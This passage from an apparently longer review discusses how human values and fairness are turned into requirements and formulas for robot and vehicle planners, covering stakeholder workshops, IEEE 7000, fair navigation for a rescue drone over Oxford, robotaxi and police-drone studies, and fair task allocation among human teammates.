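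Sixteen people from companies connected with automated vehicles attended, most of them engineers. They worked in groups of three or four, separated from their colleagues. Before hearing about the method, they spent 15 minutes on a design problem in which a car is 100 feet from a pedestrian crossing on a road with a 25 mph speed limit, and a person at the kerb has a 20% chance of stepping out. The groups received the relevant California law and graphs of stopping distances and injuries, and had to decide what the car should do.

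The workshop participants then learned the method and applied it in short steps. They listed direct and indirect stakeholders, wrote down goals and values for three to five of them, and described up to four value tensions by completing the sentence "value 1 conflicts with value 2 because". Next they tried to resolve one tension by dissolving it with a solution that satisfied both values, such as a footbridge, by compromising so that each was partly satisfied, or by giving up one value for the other. Finally they sketched a solution and discussed the exercise. The whole workshop took four hours.

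The clearest change was in the stakeholder lists. Some groups initially considered the pedestrian and the people in the car, and their later lists were much longer. Participants said they had noticed people they would otherwise have missed, and several thought they could use the method at work. The longer lists are weaker evidence than they seem, because the instructions encouraged each group to list at least 20 stakeholders. Millar and colleagues report no comparison group and no before-and-after scoring of the solutions. Only the engineers represented pedestrians, by imagining their views, and one participant remarked that real stakeholders might give surprising answers.

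Participants also had trouble with the parts that matter most for a formal model. They found values much harder to name than stakeholders, and complained that they had no logical way to decide which stakeholders to consider first. The researchers had deliberately left this open to discourage obvious choices. Groups could also offer a general principle or a plan for further consultation as their solution, so they could finish the workshop without deciding how fast the car should approach the crossing.

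### From value profiles to numerical targets

An earlier Dutch project did measure how important people consider different values in automated cars. Flipse and Puylaert (2017), in *Organizing a Collaborative Development of Technological Design Requirements Using a Constructive Dialogue*, interviewed one representative each from government, manufacturers, likely buyers and other road users, and two experts from a motoring association. The interviewees made a brochure for their ideal automated car, since people find it hard to discuss values in the abstract. Three experts sorted the 72 resulting statements into seven values, and the researchers added security, which often appeared in the literature. In a survey, 144 people then divided 80 points among the eight values. Safety ranked highest overall, though manufacturers gave it less weight than the other groups did. Only seven manufacturers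 responded, and their answers varied widely.

The researchers then held a pilot and two workshops to turn the values into norms and requirements. They could not find real representatives who could attend, so engineering students and graduates played the four roles. The participants translated safety into fewer accidents, then into 95% fewer accidents than current cars cause. They translated traffic flow into less congestion, then into travel times for non-users no longer than today's.

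The requirement on travel times protects people without automated cars, whom the norm did not mention. Without it, average congestion could fall while they waited longer. The accident target, however, leaves out the feeling of being safe, which one participant, playing a non-user, wanted safety to include. A car that frightens cyclists by passing very close could still meet the target. The figure of 95% is also a choice, because "fewer accidents" would fit 50% or 99% equally well.

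A car approaching a junction cannot observe the accident rate of a whole fleet, so an engineer would still have to turn the accident target into something the car can plan with, such as a maximum collision probability per kilometre. Flipse and Puylaert stress that they wanted to demonstrate a method and do not claim valid findings about automated cars. It remains unknown whether real manufacturers and cyclists would agree as readily as the students did.

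### The IEEE 7000 standard

The most formal attempt to turn values into requirements is IEEE 7000 (IEEE, 2021), a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards. The IEEE approved the project in 2016 and published the standard in September 2021. It is still active, with no revision project listed. An international edition, *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), followed in November 2022.

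The standard sets out five processes. In the first four, a team describes how the system will operate and in what context, elicits and ranks the values at stake, defines ethical requirements, and uses a risk analysis to guide the design. The fifth covers transparency. The team also keeps a record that links each requirement to the value behind it, much as the values hierarchy does, so that someone can later find out why a robot has a certain limit.

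Use of the standard is voluntary. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applied the standard's method to a career-counselling chatbot to find out which values mattered and which chatbot features undermined them. The paper lists smart toys, food-delivery apps and telemedicine platforms among earlier cases. The City of Vienna announced in 2024 that it would use the method to improve its web portal. Most of these are information services, so they provide little evidence about robots that plan their own movements.

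The standard's main limitation for a robot's planner is in its scope, where ISO/IEC/IEEE state that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. A team could follow all five processes and still have to choose between the two measures of footage on its own. Software can check the finished requirements for conflicts, as Silva Junior and colleagues do for a medical body sensor network, but consistent requirements may still be the wrong ones. Two teams may also start from different values, since *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) found that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) adds that the standard focuses on developers and only partly covers deployment and monitoring.

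### The formalism trap

Andrew Selbst and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2019. Designers fall into what they call the formalism trap when they fail to account for the full meaning of a social concept. They write that fairness can be "procedural, contextual, and contestable" (quoted in Aizenberg and van den Hoven), and that mathematics cannot resolve it.

The hospital delivery robot illustrates all three features. A formula based on waiting times gives two hospitals the same score if every ward in both waits equally long for medicine. But if nurses in only one of them can find out why a delivery was late and object to the robot's priorities, that hospital has the fairer procedure. Context matters because equal waits may be fair for two similar wards but unfair for intensive care and physiotherapy. Staff may also disagree about whether the robot should equalise waits at all or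 always serve the sickest patients first. They can calculate how each rule would affect every ward, but the calculation does not determine which rule is fair.

An engineer can respond by adding to the model. Weighting each wait by medical urgency accounts for some of the context, and the robot could explain its delays. These additions help, but none can settle the argument, because people can still disagree about the urgency weights and who should set them.

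The objection is a convincing argument against treating any formula as a definition of fairness. Formulas can still be useful, since a limit on unequal waits can rule out some unfair plans. The hospital falls into the trap when it treats a robot that stays within the limit as fair and stops listening to complaints.

### Reflexive design and its four tests

Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, accept much of this criticism and ask how people who still build such models should proceed. In reflexive design, designers examine their own role and choices as well as what they are designing. Fish and Stark agree with earlier critics of VSD that a value is better treated as a hypothesis about a situation than as a ready-made formula. They propose four tests for such a hypothesis, which the home robot's second privacy measure can illustrate.

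| Test | Question for the designers | A possible problem with counting footage without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Value fidelity | Does the model represent the value as people in this setting understand it? | The husband may feel watched even though he agreed |
| Accuracy | Do the data and the stand-in measures match reality? | The robot may mistake the neighbour for someone who has agreed |
| Value legibility | Does the model include the effects that matter morally, or does someone deal with them in another way? | The formula ignores who sees the footage later |
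| Value contestation | Which assumptions could people dispute, and whose objections count? | The neighbour had no say in how long her permission lasts |

The tests apply throughout a project. Before modelling, a team should include people the system will affect, state its goals and consider whether to build a model at all. Fish and Stark point out that a designer can make any system look fair by redefining fairness to fit what the system does. Writing down goals in advance, and answering questions such as "equality of what?", makes this harder. During design, the team decides which variables to include and what each stands for. Afterwards, it checks the model's assumptions and people's reactions, including attempts to game the system, and revises the model as circumstances change.

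When a model is too narrow, Selbst and colleagues recommend widening it to include more of the social setting. Fish and Stark reply that a bigger model may be no better, because even the interaction of two people is extremely hard to model. They would instead look for outcomes that violate the designers' values and that the model cannot represent, then deal with those inside or outside the model. For the home robot, a lens cover that the neighbour can close herself may do more good than adding a term for her unease to the formula.

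Value fidelity answers the point about context well, because it ties a model to the setting its designers built it for. Reflexive design partly answers the point about procedure. It improves how a team builds and revises the model, but people who join the ward later still need a way to object. The tests do least for contestability because, like VSD itself, they do not tell designers whose view should prevail. A company could hear every objection and keep its measure unchanged.

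The tests also have no pass mark, and in 2021 the method still needed pilot projects, as Fish and Stark acknowledge. More generally, van de Poel wrote in 2024 that there were no good methods for checking whether a design embeds the intended values.

Another limit is that some ideas of fairness have rarely been put into formulas. Fish and Stark found that formal definitions of fairness in machine learning mostly drew on equality of opportunity, on what people deserve or on welfare. Few drew on Kantian or libertarian ethics, or on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that equality means people relating to each other as equals. A modeller who holds Anderson's view cannot just compare average outcomes between groups, because two groups could receive the same service while one has to beg for it. Fish and Stark leave open whether such theories do not lend themselves to mathematics or whether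 modellers have simply preferred theories that are easier to write down.

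## Fairness in where a robot goes

A robot that searches, guides or delivers benefits the people near its route the most. People of different ages, incomes and ethnicities often live in different parts of a city, so choosing where the robot goes first can unintentionally favour one group. This is a form of indirect discrimination, in which a policy has worse effects on members of a group without targeting that group. *Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) studies how this arises in robot navigation and turns several theories of justice into formulas for a route planner.

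### A rescue drone over Oxford

One example is a drone that looks for victims in Oxford after a disaster such as an earthquake. The drone starts from the fire station in the city centre, can fly only a limited distance, and has to return to the station to recharge and reload. Its planner uses the 2011 census of England, which gives the number of people living in each part of the city and their age, ethnicity and gender. All three are protected characteristics, meaning that unequal treatment based on them is morally or legally suspect.

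The city centre is densely populated, so a planner built to find many people might search thoroughly around the robot's base there. Brandão and colleagues simulated such a search over about one square kilometre. More than 50% of the people it found were aged 20 to 24, compared with about 15% of the city's population, because the centre is full of students. Older residents tend to live further from the centre and further apart.

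Whether this is unfair depends on what the drone is for. A common principle in disaster response is to help those most at risk first, and healthy students could probably survive longer without help than older people. By that standard, the search uses up the drone's battery on the wrong people. A harder case is a drone that finds the people most at risk but also favours white residents because they live slightly closer to the base. Supporters of affirmative action would still object, since housing markets and urban policy helped determine who lives where.

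The simulation treats everyone who lives in a map cell as found once the drone's path crosses that cell, and it includes no collapsed buildings or missed detections. The census records where people live, which may not be where they are at noon on a working day or during the university vacation.

### Places and people

A planner can be designed to be fair to places or to people. A hospital robot that visits every ward equally often is fair to places, while one that gives male and female patients equal attention is fair to people. Roboticists could already express a kind of fairness to places in linear temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events. For example, a rule might require that if the robot visits region 1, it eventually visits region 2. The rule doesn't account for who lives in region 2 or how long they wait.

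For fairness to places, let c(k) be the number of times the robot visits region k. For fairness to people, let q(a) be group a's share of everyone the robot finds, and p(a) its share of the whole population. If the robot finds 60 men and 40 women along a path, q(men) is 60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 0.6. The user chooses the number φ, and g is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root.

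| Principle | Fairness to places | Fairness to people |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | No separate formula | q(a) = p(a) for every group |
| Maximin | Maximise the smallest c(k) | Maximise the smallest q(a) |
| Sufficientarian | c(k) > φ, or c(k) ÷ Σⱼ c(j) > φ | q(a) > φ for every group |
| Prioritarian | Maximise Σₖ g(c(k)) | Maximise Σₐ g(q(a)) |
| Affirmative action | c(k) ÷ Σⱼ c(j) = φ | q matches a chosen distribution |

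Demographic parity is an egalitarian principle. If each group's share of the people found equals its share of the city's population, members of every group have the same chance of rescue. Maximin comes from John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough and care less about inequality above that level. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Affirmative action aims at a particular mix, such as 20 younger people for every 80 older ones. Demographic parity is the special case in which that mix matches the city's population.

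Critics of demographic parity object that some inequalities result from people's own choices. Luck egalitarians, for example, regard an inequality as unfair only if it comes from something beyond a person's control. They might accept a lower chance of rescue for someone who ignored an evacuation order, but not for someone who could only afford a flat far from the fire station. To follow this principle, a planner would need to know why people are where they are, which a census does not record.

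### Four plans and two groups

Suppose two groups of equal size live in a city, and the drone can follow one of four plans. Each number is how many hundreds of a group's members the drone would find.

| Plan | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total | Sum of square roots | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4.16 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4.45 | 4 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.24 | 4.5 |
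| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.00 | 4 |

A planner that maximises the total picks A, which finds the most people but almost nobody from group 2. One that maximises the prioritarian sum of square roots picks B, and a maximin planner picks C. A sufficientarian planner's choice depends on the threshold. If it has to find at least 400 people from each group and then as many as possible overall, it picks B. Only C meets a minimum of 450, and no option meets a minimum of 500. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) also lists Nash welfare, which is the product of the groups' benefits. B has the highest product, at 24.

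An egalitarian can also subtract a penalty for inequality from the total. With benefits u₁ and u₂ for the two groups, the planner then maximises u₁ + u₂ − α|u₁ − u₂|. It chooses A when the weight α is below 1/7, B when α is between 1/7 and 1/2, and C when α is higher. A small change in α can therefore change the plan, so people who agree that inequality is bad in itself could still send the drone to different places.

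Strict equality can select a plan that is worse for one group and no better for the other. If C is unavailable, a hard constraint that the two groups must benefit equally rules out A and B and leaves D, which finds 200 fewer people from group 1 than B does and nobody extra from group 2. Philosophers call the objection to equality based on such outcomes the levelling-down objection. The soft penalty avoids the problem in this example, because D scores 8 and B scores 10 − 2α, so D would score higher only if α were above 1.

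The formulas for people have a similar weakness, because they use shares of the people found. Brandão and colleagues describe their maximin rule as raising the chance of being found for the least likely group, but the formula raises that group's share instead. In a city with 900 people in the majority and 100 in the minority, a path that finds 90 and 10 of them gives everyone a 10% chance of being found, and the minority's share is 0.1. A path that finds 10 and 10 raises that share to 0.5, so the formula ranks it higher, even though it finds 80 fewer people from the majority and no more from the minority. The sufficientarian formula has the same problem. A minimum share of 0.1 for each age group is impossible with more than ten groups, because the shares would add up to more than one. Dividing the number found in each group by the size of that group would fix both formulas.

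### Why the definitions conflict

No plan in the example satisfies every principle, and more computing power would not produce one. The best-known conflict of this kind concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica found in 2016 that the program wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. Its developers replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both groups. Both definitions of fairness are reasonable, but researchers later proved that an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both if the groups reoffend at different rates.

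Brandão and colleagues point out that each definition suited the side that used it. A court wants to know how far it can rely on a prediction, while a defendant mainly wants to avoid a wrong one. People could disagree over a rescue drone in the same way. The response coordinator may want the highest total, while an older resident on the edge of the city may think the worst-off should come first.

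Some principles can suit a setting better than others. Brandão and colleagues suggest minimum levels of service for self-driving taxis, because public transport often has them. For a hospital robot, they suggest fixed ratios, so that patients with the most urgent needs get several times as much attention as the rest. *From Learning to Relearning* also argues that a single measure for all robots is impractical, because robots encounter such different people and situations.

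### What the fairer search found

In their experiment, Brandão and colleagues chose demographic parity on age. They looked for routes that found many people, with a mix of ages close to the city's. They estimated the Pareto front with an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random routes, repeatedly varies them and keeps the best. They measured unfairness as the distance between the two age distributions, described as ranging from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete opposites. But the formula in the preprint's appendix differs from the standard definition and has no upper limit, so the distances are more useful for comparing routes than as absolute scores.

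On the routes along the estimated front, 17 to 22% of the people found were aged 20 to 24. The drone found the most people on a route that moved between densely populated areas of both younger and older residents. It found slightly more people this way than with the naive plan of searching the centre thoroughly, and with much less unfairness. To come closer to parity than this, the drone had to find fewer people, because reaching scattered older residents takes more flying.

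No route reached exact parity. The people along one flight are very unlikely to have exactly the same mix of ages as the whole city, and an evolutionary algorithm checks only some of the possible routes. Requiring exact parity would probably have left the planner without a route, so a designer would have to decide how much deviation to allow.

Other targets were harder to meet. The distance never fell below 0.46 when the target was equal numbers from every age category, or below 0.7 when it was equal numbers from every ethnic category. Oxford's population is mostly white English, so a drone could approach an equal ethnic mix only by avoiding most of the city's residents.

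The researchers also compared parity on gender with a target of exactly half men and half women. The 50–50 target led to a route that found fewer men and fewer women, but this loss must come at least partly from the approximate search, which missed better routes. For each target, they compared the routes that found the most people, and an exact search would have returned the same route both times, since the route that finds the most people in Oxford does not depend on the fairness target. Plan D therefore illustrates the danger of levelling down more clearly.

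Parity on one characteristic did not extend to the others. A route chosen for its ethnic mix still had a skewed mix of ages and genders. A response team could correct for age and later discover that its drone favours wealthy neighbourhoods. Brandão and colleagues conclude that designers should expect to revise their definition of fairness after seeing its effects.

### Why standard planners cannot add up fairness

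The evolutionary algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best route. Roboticists usually prefer planners such as A*, which can guarantee the best route if the quantity being minimized adds up step by step. Distance and battery use add up this way, but the age mix of everyone found along the route does not, because the effect of the next street depends on whom the drone has already found.

Suppose the drone should find equal numbers of young and old people, and two routes lead to the same crossroads. On the northern route it finds 10 young and 10 old people, and on the southern route it finds 20 young people and no old people. The only way home from the crossroads passes 20 more old people. A planner that keeps only the fairest route to each point would discard the southern route at the crossroads. But by the time it gets home, the drone would have found 10 young and 30 old people by the northern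 route, and 20 of each by the southern route.

A* can safely discard the worse of two routes to a point if the choice between them doesn't affect the score of the rest of the journey. Researchers call such problems Markovian, which gives the Markov decision process (MDP) its name. Group fairness is not Markovian because it depends on the robot's history.

One way round the difficulty is to use a substitute that can be summed along the route, as Brandão and colleagues did with the difference between each cell's age mix and the city's. In the crossroads example, this substitute would penalise both the street of young people and the street of old people, although together they give a perfect balance. It may also steer a robot away from neighbourhoods where a minority is concentrated, because their residents differ most from the city's average.

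In Oxford the substitute led to about twice as much unfairness as the original measure, with too many young people among those found. The routes that found the most people reached around 33,000 under either measure. Brandão and colleagues used the same evolutionary algorithm for both so that differences between algorithms would not distort the comparison, but they expect the gap to vary from problem to problem. They worry more about planners with a mathematical guarantee, because users may not realise that the guarantee covers only the substitute.

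The other way around the difficulty is to include in the state the number of people found so far in each group. The planner then treats "at the crossroads with 10 young and 10 old" and "at the crossroads with 20 young" as different states, and keeps both. This makes the problem much larger. Even if the planner counted only in hundreds, with two groups of up to 33,000 people between them, it would need about 55,000 versions of every place on the map.

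Alamdari and colleagues worked out when a finite memory is enough to track the status of each person or group affected, such as the number of deliveries received so far. The statuses must take a limited number of values, and a machine with a fixed number of internal states must be able to update them. A count that grows forever doesn't meet these conditions, but a rescue flight ends, so its counts have a limit. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older events less and less weight, which keeps the memory bounded however long the robot operates. Adopting this method is also a moral choice, because a neighbourhood that the robot neglected last year would gradually lose its claim to extra visits.

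### Fairness along the way

A robot that remembers the past can also be fair during a mission, not just at the end. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the difference with 80,000 doses of vaccine for two countries. In one schedule, country A receives 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then country B receives the same. In the other, each country receives 10,000 doses a month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either schedule, but under the first, people in country B spend two months without any vaccine.

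The paper therefore distinguishes long-term fairness, which is measured only at the end, from periodic fairness, which is measured at regular intervals, and anytime fairness, which is measured at every step. Bounded fairness is measured at moments that designers choose, such as after every million doses. Designers also have to decide whether an early disadvantage and a later advantage can cancel out. They can if the planner adds up each country's gains and losses before scoring unfairness. If it scores unfairness at each step and then adds up the scores, both count against the plan.

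Timing matters especially in coverage, where a robot eventually visits everywhere in an area. A drone that searches all of Oxford finds everyone in every group, so it satisfies demographic parity at the end, but older residents may wait for hours while it searches the centre. *Socially Fair Coverage* (Brandão, 2021) addresses this problem. According to the summary in *Robots, safety, and bias*, the publication list of the research group Civic and Responsible AI, standard coverage algorithms were biased in simulations wherever social groups lived apart, especially algorithms designed to keep the average wait short. Brandão's new algorithm minimised the unfairness accumulated at all points in time. It ran 200 times faster than the available evolutionary algorithms, covered the area faster overall, and distributed waiting times fairly across several groups.

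### Simulating first and discussing afterwards

Brandão and colleagues propose that designers write down several definitions of fairness, simulate what the robot would do under each, and bring the results to a workshop. Residents, emergency workers and officials would have a map of each route and charts of whom it reaches, and could discuss whether they accept the outcome. The simulations are meant to help because interviews and focus groups give people little information for judging a robot that nobody has built.

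This has clear advantages over asking people whether they support fairness. A participant who favours an equal share for every ethnic category might change their mind on seeing that the drone would have to avoid most of the city. The Pareto front would also show how many fewer people the drone finds for each step towards parity. The people responsible for the rescue could add what they know about damaged buildings or blocked roads.

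The Oxford study ends before the workshop is held, however, and its disaster is hypothetical. It shows that the simulation produces results worth discussing, but not that discussing them would lead to better decisions. It also does not show whether residents would see the chosen route as fair, and they might find the charts hard to follow. The researchers admit that their measure, a distance between distributions, is not intuitive, and suggest that it could be replaced by the largest difference between any two groups' chances of being found.

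Like a fixed list of values, a simulation can narrow the discussion, because participants are likely to focus on the characteristics and formulas in the charts. The study used age, ethnicity and gender, but income or disability could matter just as much in a rescue. The categories within each characteristic are also open to dispute. The census lists "white British" and "white Irish" separately, and one of its age groups covers only 16 and 17 while another covers 75 to 84. Merging or splitting these groups would change what counts as parity. The researchers want everyone affected to take part in such choices but, like VSD, leave open whose view should prevail.

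A planner that aims for parity needs data on where different groups live, which someone could steal or misuse. The robot's movements might also reveal this information, since an observer who knows that a drone looks for a certain ethnic mix could follow its path and work out where a minority lives. Treating groups differently may also break the discrimination laws that parity is meant to serve.

Many places lack detailed data. In a shorter paper about the same study, also titled *Fair navigation planning*, Brandão (2020) notes that only privileged places may have a census as detailed as England's. Local people could help fill in the map, or the planner could settle for fairness to places, which needs no personal data. But regular visits to every district can still miss a small group scattered across all of them.

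### Fairness between robots

Many recent papers on fair robot planning are instead about fairness among the robots themselves. In *Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (2026), fairness means that rescue drones share the work equally. The measure is Jain's index, (Σᵢ xᵢ)² ÷ (n Σᵢ xᵢ²), where xᵢ is the workload of drone i and n is the number of drones. The index equals 1 when all the drones do the same amount of work. The proposed system reached about 0.97, compared with 0.76 for random assignment. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026) applies maximin and proportional fairness to the moving agents.

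Equal workloads are useful, for instance in keeping one drone from draining its battery early. But a swarm could score a perfect 1 for equal workloads while all its drones searched only Oxford's student quarter. Anyone who reads that a robot system is fair should therefore check whether the fairness measure covers the people the system serves.

Some methods for robot teams could quite easily be adapted to people. *Constrained Learning for Decentralized Multi-Objective Coverage Control* (2024) considers robots that must cover several maps at once, each showing where something important is. One version minimises the highest coverage cost on any map, as maximin would. Another keeps each map's cost below a threshold, much like a sufficientarian rule. If each map showed where one age group lives, the same mathematics would apply to Oxford's residents.

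### Robotaxis and the time people lose

Transport researchers have gone further in applying these principles to people, though still in simulation. *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (2025) describes a planner that moves empty cars to where demand is likely, subject to a constraint that keeps service accessible across regions.

In *Justice-informed Planning of Intermodal Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems under Operational Constraints*, Ganassoli, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) planned journeys to work in Manhattan by robotaxi, subway, bicycle and on foot. They set a travel time T that counts as good enough. If the average time for a journey between two places is t, its excess is ε = max(0, t − T), and the planner minimises the average of ε² across the population. Squaring gives long delays more weight, so one commuter 10 minutes over the threshold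 counts as much as 100 commuters each 1 minute over.

Compared with a plan that minimised average travel time, the sufficientarian plan reduced this measure by more than 20%, from 8.51 to 6.69, and lengthened the average journey by less than 3%, from 14.26 to 14.63 minutes. Most of the remaining excess was at the edges of Manhattan, mainly because people there could not afford faster transport. In the model, making public transport free brought the result close to that of a completely free system. A city that cares about sufficient access might therefore gain more from changing its fares than from changing the robotaxis' routes.

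The formula also misses inequality among commuters who make the same journey, because it uses their average time. Some of them could have a fast route every day and others a slow one. Ganassoli and colleagues suggest that commuters could take turns, which would require the system to record who had the slow route last time.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places*, examined delays once a fleet is on the road. They simulated trips sampled from taxi records in Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco and divided each trip's actual time by its time on empty roads. The result depends on this measure, since a five-minute hold-up doubles a five-minute trip but adds only 10% to a 50-minute trip. Whether short or long trips fared worse varied with the city and the routing method.

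After adjusting for trip length, the researchers still found that some neighbourhoods had longer delays than others. The gap grew as traffic increased, and it was larger when they grouped trips by origin than by destination. Their remedy regularly reroutes a limited number of the most delayed vehicles around places where vehicles have recently had to wait. This reduced both the fleet's total delay and the gap between neighbourhoods. In the standard test, all the trips began at the same moment, which makes congestion worse than on a normal day. The study also had no data on passengers' income or ethnicity, so it cannot show which social groups lose the most time.

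### When the robot is a burden

The Oxford drone helps the people it flies over, but delivery drones can disturb them with noise. A 2023 study by Zhou and Brandão, included in Civic and Responsible AI's list, simulated this noise using real population data. Noise rose quickly with fleet size, and some of the loudest areas were far from any warehouse or charging station. The researchers' algorithm spread the noise more evenly across the city, though they caution that a purely technical solution has limits. Spreading the noise also disturbs people who had none before, so a designer has to decide whether it is better to disturb many people a little or a few people a lot.

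Police drones in Chula Vista, California, provide evidence from real flights, although human pilots control them. WIRED analysed about 10,000 flights between July 2021 and September 2023. Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024) reports that this analysis found the cameras captured poorer residents far more often than wealthier ones. Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times* adds that drones spent 10 times longer above a typical block in the working-class, largely immigrant west of the city than above one in the east. An average flight passed over 13 census blocks and could expose about 4,700 residents.

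The police say that the drones respond to emergency calls rather than patrolling at random, and that they save lives and prevent unnecessary contact with officers. WIRED could not link about one flight in ten to a call. Even if every flight had answered a call, residents below the route would have been exposed to the cameras because of calls made by others. A flight may help residents near an emergency while filming their neighbours, so a fair planner would need to count the help and the exposure separately. It could then compare routes to the same emergency by how many people each route exposes and how often the drone has already flown over those people.

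### When hiding personal data helps

A robot can also favour people because of what its software infers about them. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI models choose which of two equally distant human resources officers a robot should go to with a confidential document about leave. Tom was 25 and Asian, and Mary was 55 and American. Across 100 runs, three models consistently sent the robot to Mary, which would leave her with all the work. Tom and Mary differed in age, gender and background, so the test cannot show which difference caused the choice.

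The researchers measured unfairness as the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' expected burdens. Equal burdens give a score of 0. If Mary receives three tasks for every one of Tom's, the ratio is 3 and the score is about 1.1. The researchers then added random noise to the personal details before passing them to the model. This method, called differential privacy, limits how much anyone can learn about the original data. The more noise they added, the more evenly the robot divided its visits. They also proved that the unfairness score has an upper limit, which falls as privacy becomes stronger.

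The proof assumes that the protected characteristics are independent of the other information the robot uses. That is plausible for two officers at the same distance, but not for a city where students live in the centre and older people live further out. Hiding residents' ages from the naive Oxford planner would have made no difference, because it never used them. It sent the drone to the students because of population density alone. To correct that bias, the planner needs the age data that Liu and colleagues would blur.

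## Fairness in how a robot shares its help and attention

A robot that works with several people has to decide whom to help next. Claure (2024) points out in *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* that it may be sharing physical things, such as tools, or attention, such as where it looks. The rescue drone over Oxford never meets most of the people it searches for, but teammates can see who gets more and have to keep working with the robot and each other, so their reactions matter as well as their shares.

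### A guaranteed minimum share

A factory robot brings engine parts to two workers and must learn which one is faster. It has to try both to find out, but every delivery to the slower worker reduces output. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, gives each worker i a score:

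UCBᵢ = mᵢ + 2√(ln T ÷ nᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the worker's average performance so far on a scale from 0 to 1, nᵢ is the number of deliveries the worker has received, and T is the total number planned. The next delivery goes to the worker with the higher score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the worker receives more deliveries. Over a long shift, the slower worker gets hardly any deliveries.

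Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, added a hard constraint that guarantees everyone a minimum share v. After any number of deliveries t, each person's count must satisfy

nᵢ ÷ t ≥ v − 1/t

The term 1/t is there because nobody can receive a fraction of a delivery. To meet the constraint, the robot works in blocks of 1/v deliveries, reserves one delivery in each block for each person, and assigns the rest by UCB score. With two workers and a minimum of 1/4, the first delivery in every four goes to one worker, the third goes to the other, and the second and fourth go to whoever has the higher score.

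Suppose the fast worker finishes 10 parts per delivery and the slow one finishes 6. Once the robot has learned who is faster, the next 12 deliveries work out as follows.

| Minimum share | Deliveries to fast worker | Deliveries to slow worker | Parts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 120 |
| 25% | 9 | 3 | 108 |
| 33% | 8 | 4 | 104 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | 96 |

Claure and colleagues proved that the output lost while the robot is still learning grows only slowly with the number of deliveries. But they measured this loss against a robot that already knows who is faster and obeys the same minimum, so it excludes the output lost because of the minimum itself, such as the 12 parts in the second row.

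A second version of the algorithm sometimes picks a person at random. This guarantees the minimum only on average, so an unlucky worker could still wait a long time. *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Cuellar and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to people who are better at some tasks than at others.

### Trust and performance in a game of Tetris

Claure and colleagues tested the strict version online with 282 people. Pairs played Tetris for a joint score. In each of a game's 30 turns, the algorithm, introduced to them as a robot, chose which player would control the next seven pieces. Each player's minimum share of turns was 25%, 33% or 50%, depending on the group. The researchers expected a lower minimum to raise team scores but reduce the weaker players' trust.

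Weaker players trusted the system more with a minimum of 33% than with 25%. Trust was also higher at 50% than at 25%, but that difference was not statistically significant. The evidence is modest, because the test statistic for the overall effect on trust corresponds to a p-value of about 0.045 (the paper prints 0.025), close to the usual cutoff of 0.05.

Team scores did not differ significantly, and the median score was higher when the minimum was higher. One possible reason is that weaker players scored less per turn when the minimum was low, perhaps because they tried less hard when they played less. If so, the algorithm wrongly treats skill as fixed, and a robot that neglects someone partly causes the poor performance it then uses as a reason to give them less.

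Another reason may be that the robot often shared the turns fairly evenly. In a game of 30 turns, the bonus for uncertainty is large. If the stronger player has had 20 turns and the weaker one 10, the formula gives the next free turn to the stronger player only if their average is at least 0.34 higher, about a third of the scale. In pilot games, an algorithm with no minimum shared the turns much as the 25% version did, so the researchers left out the version with no minimum. The study therefore cannot show what happens when a robot really neglects someone. It also used no physical robot, and people may react differently to a machine that visibly turns away from them.

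Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the three minimums. The 25% group was the only one in which weaker players rated their own share as significantly less fair than stronger players rated theirs (3.97 against 4.82 out of 7). One participant thought it made sense to give the more competent player more turns, but added that this "was why it felt unfair".

### Why an equal share can feel unfair

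That participant was torn between equality and what the psychologist J. Stacy Adams called equity. In Adams's theory from the 1960s, people compare the ratio of what they get out of a job to what they put in, and feel fairly treated when it is the same for everyone. If one worker puts in six hours and another three, equal pay gives the first half the hourly rate of the second.

In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated robot that assigned cookie-decorating tasks on a screen. Each participant had one teammate, which was really a program. Their first formula counted an allocation as fair if both teammates did similar amounts of work that they were good at and similar amounts that they liked. Six participants worked with a robot that followed this formula. If the formula had matched their sense of fairness, they would have rated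 the robot 7 out of 7, but the average rating was 3.33. A robot that assigned tasks based only on output was rated 2.67.

Balancing ability held back the abler teammate, who wanted more of the tasks they did best. Chang and colleagues note that people in earlier research judged this kind of allocation fair when they viewed it from outside, as a supervisor would. A manager and a worker could therefore disagree about whether the same schedule is fair.

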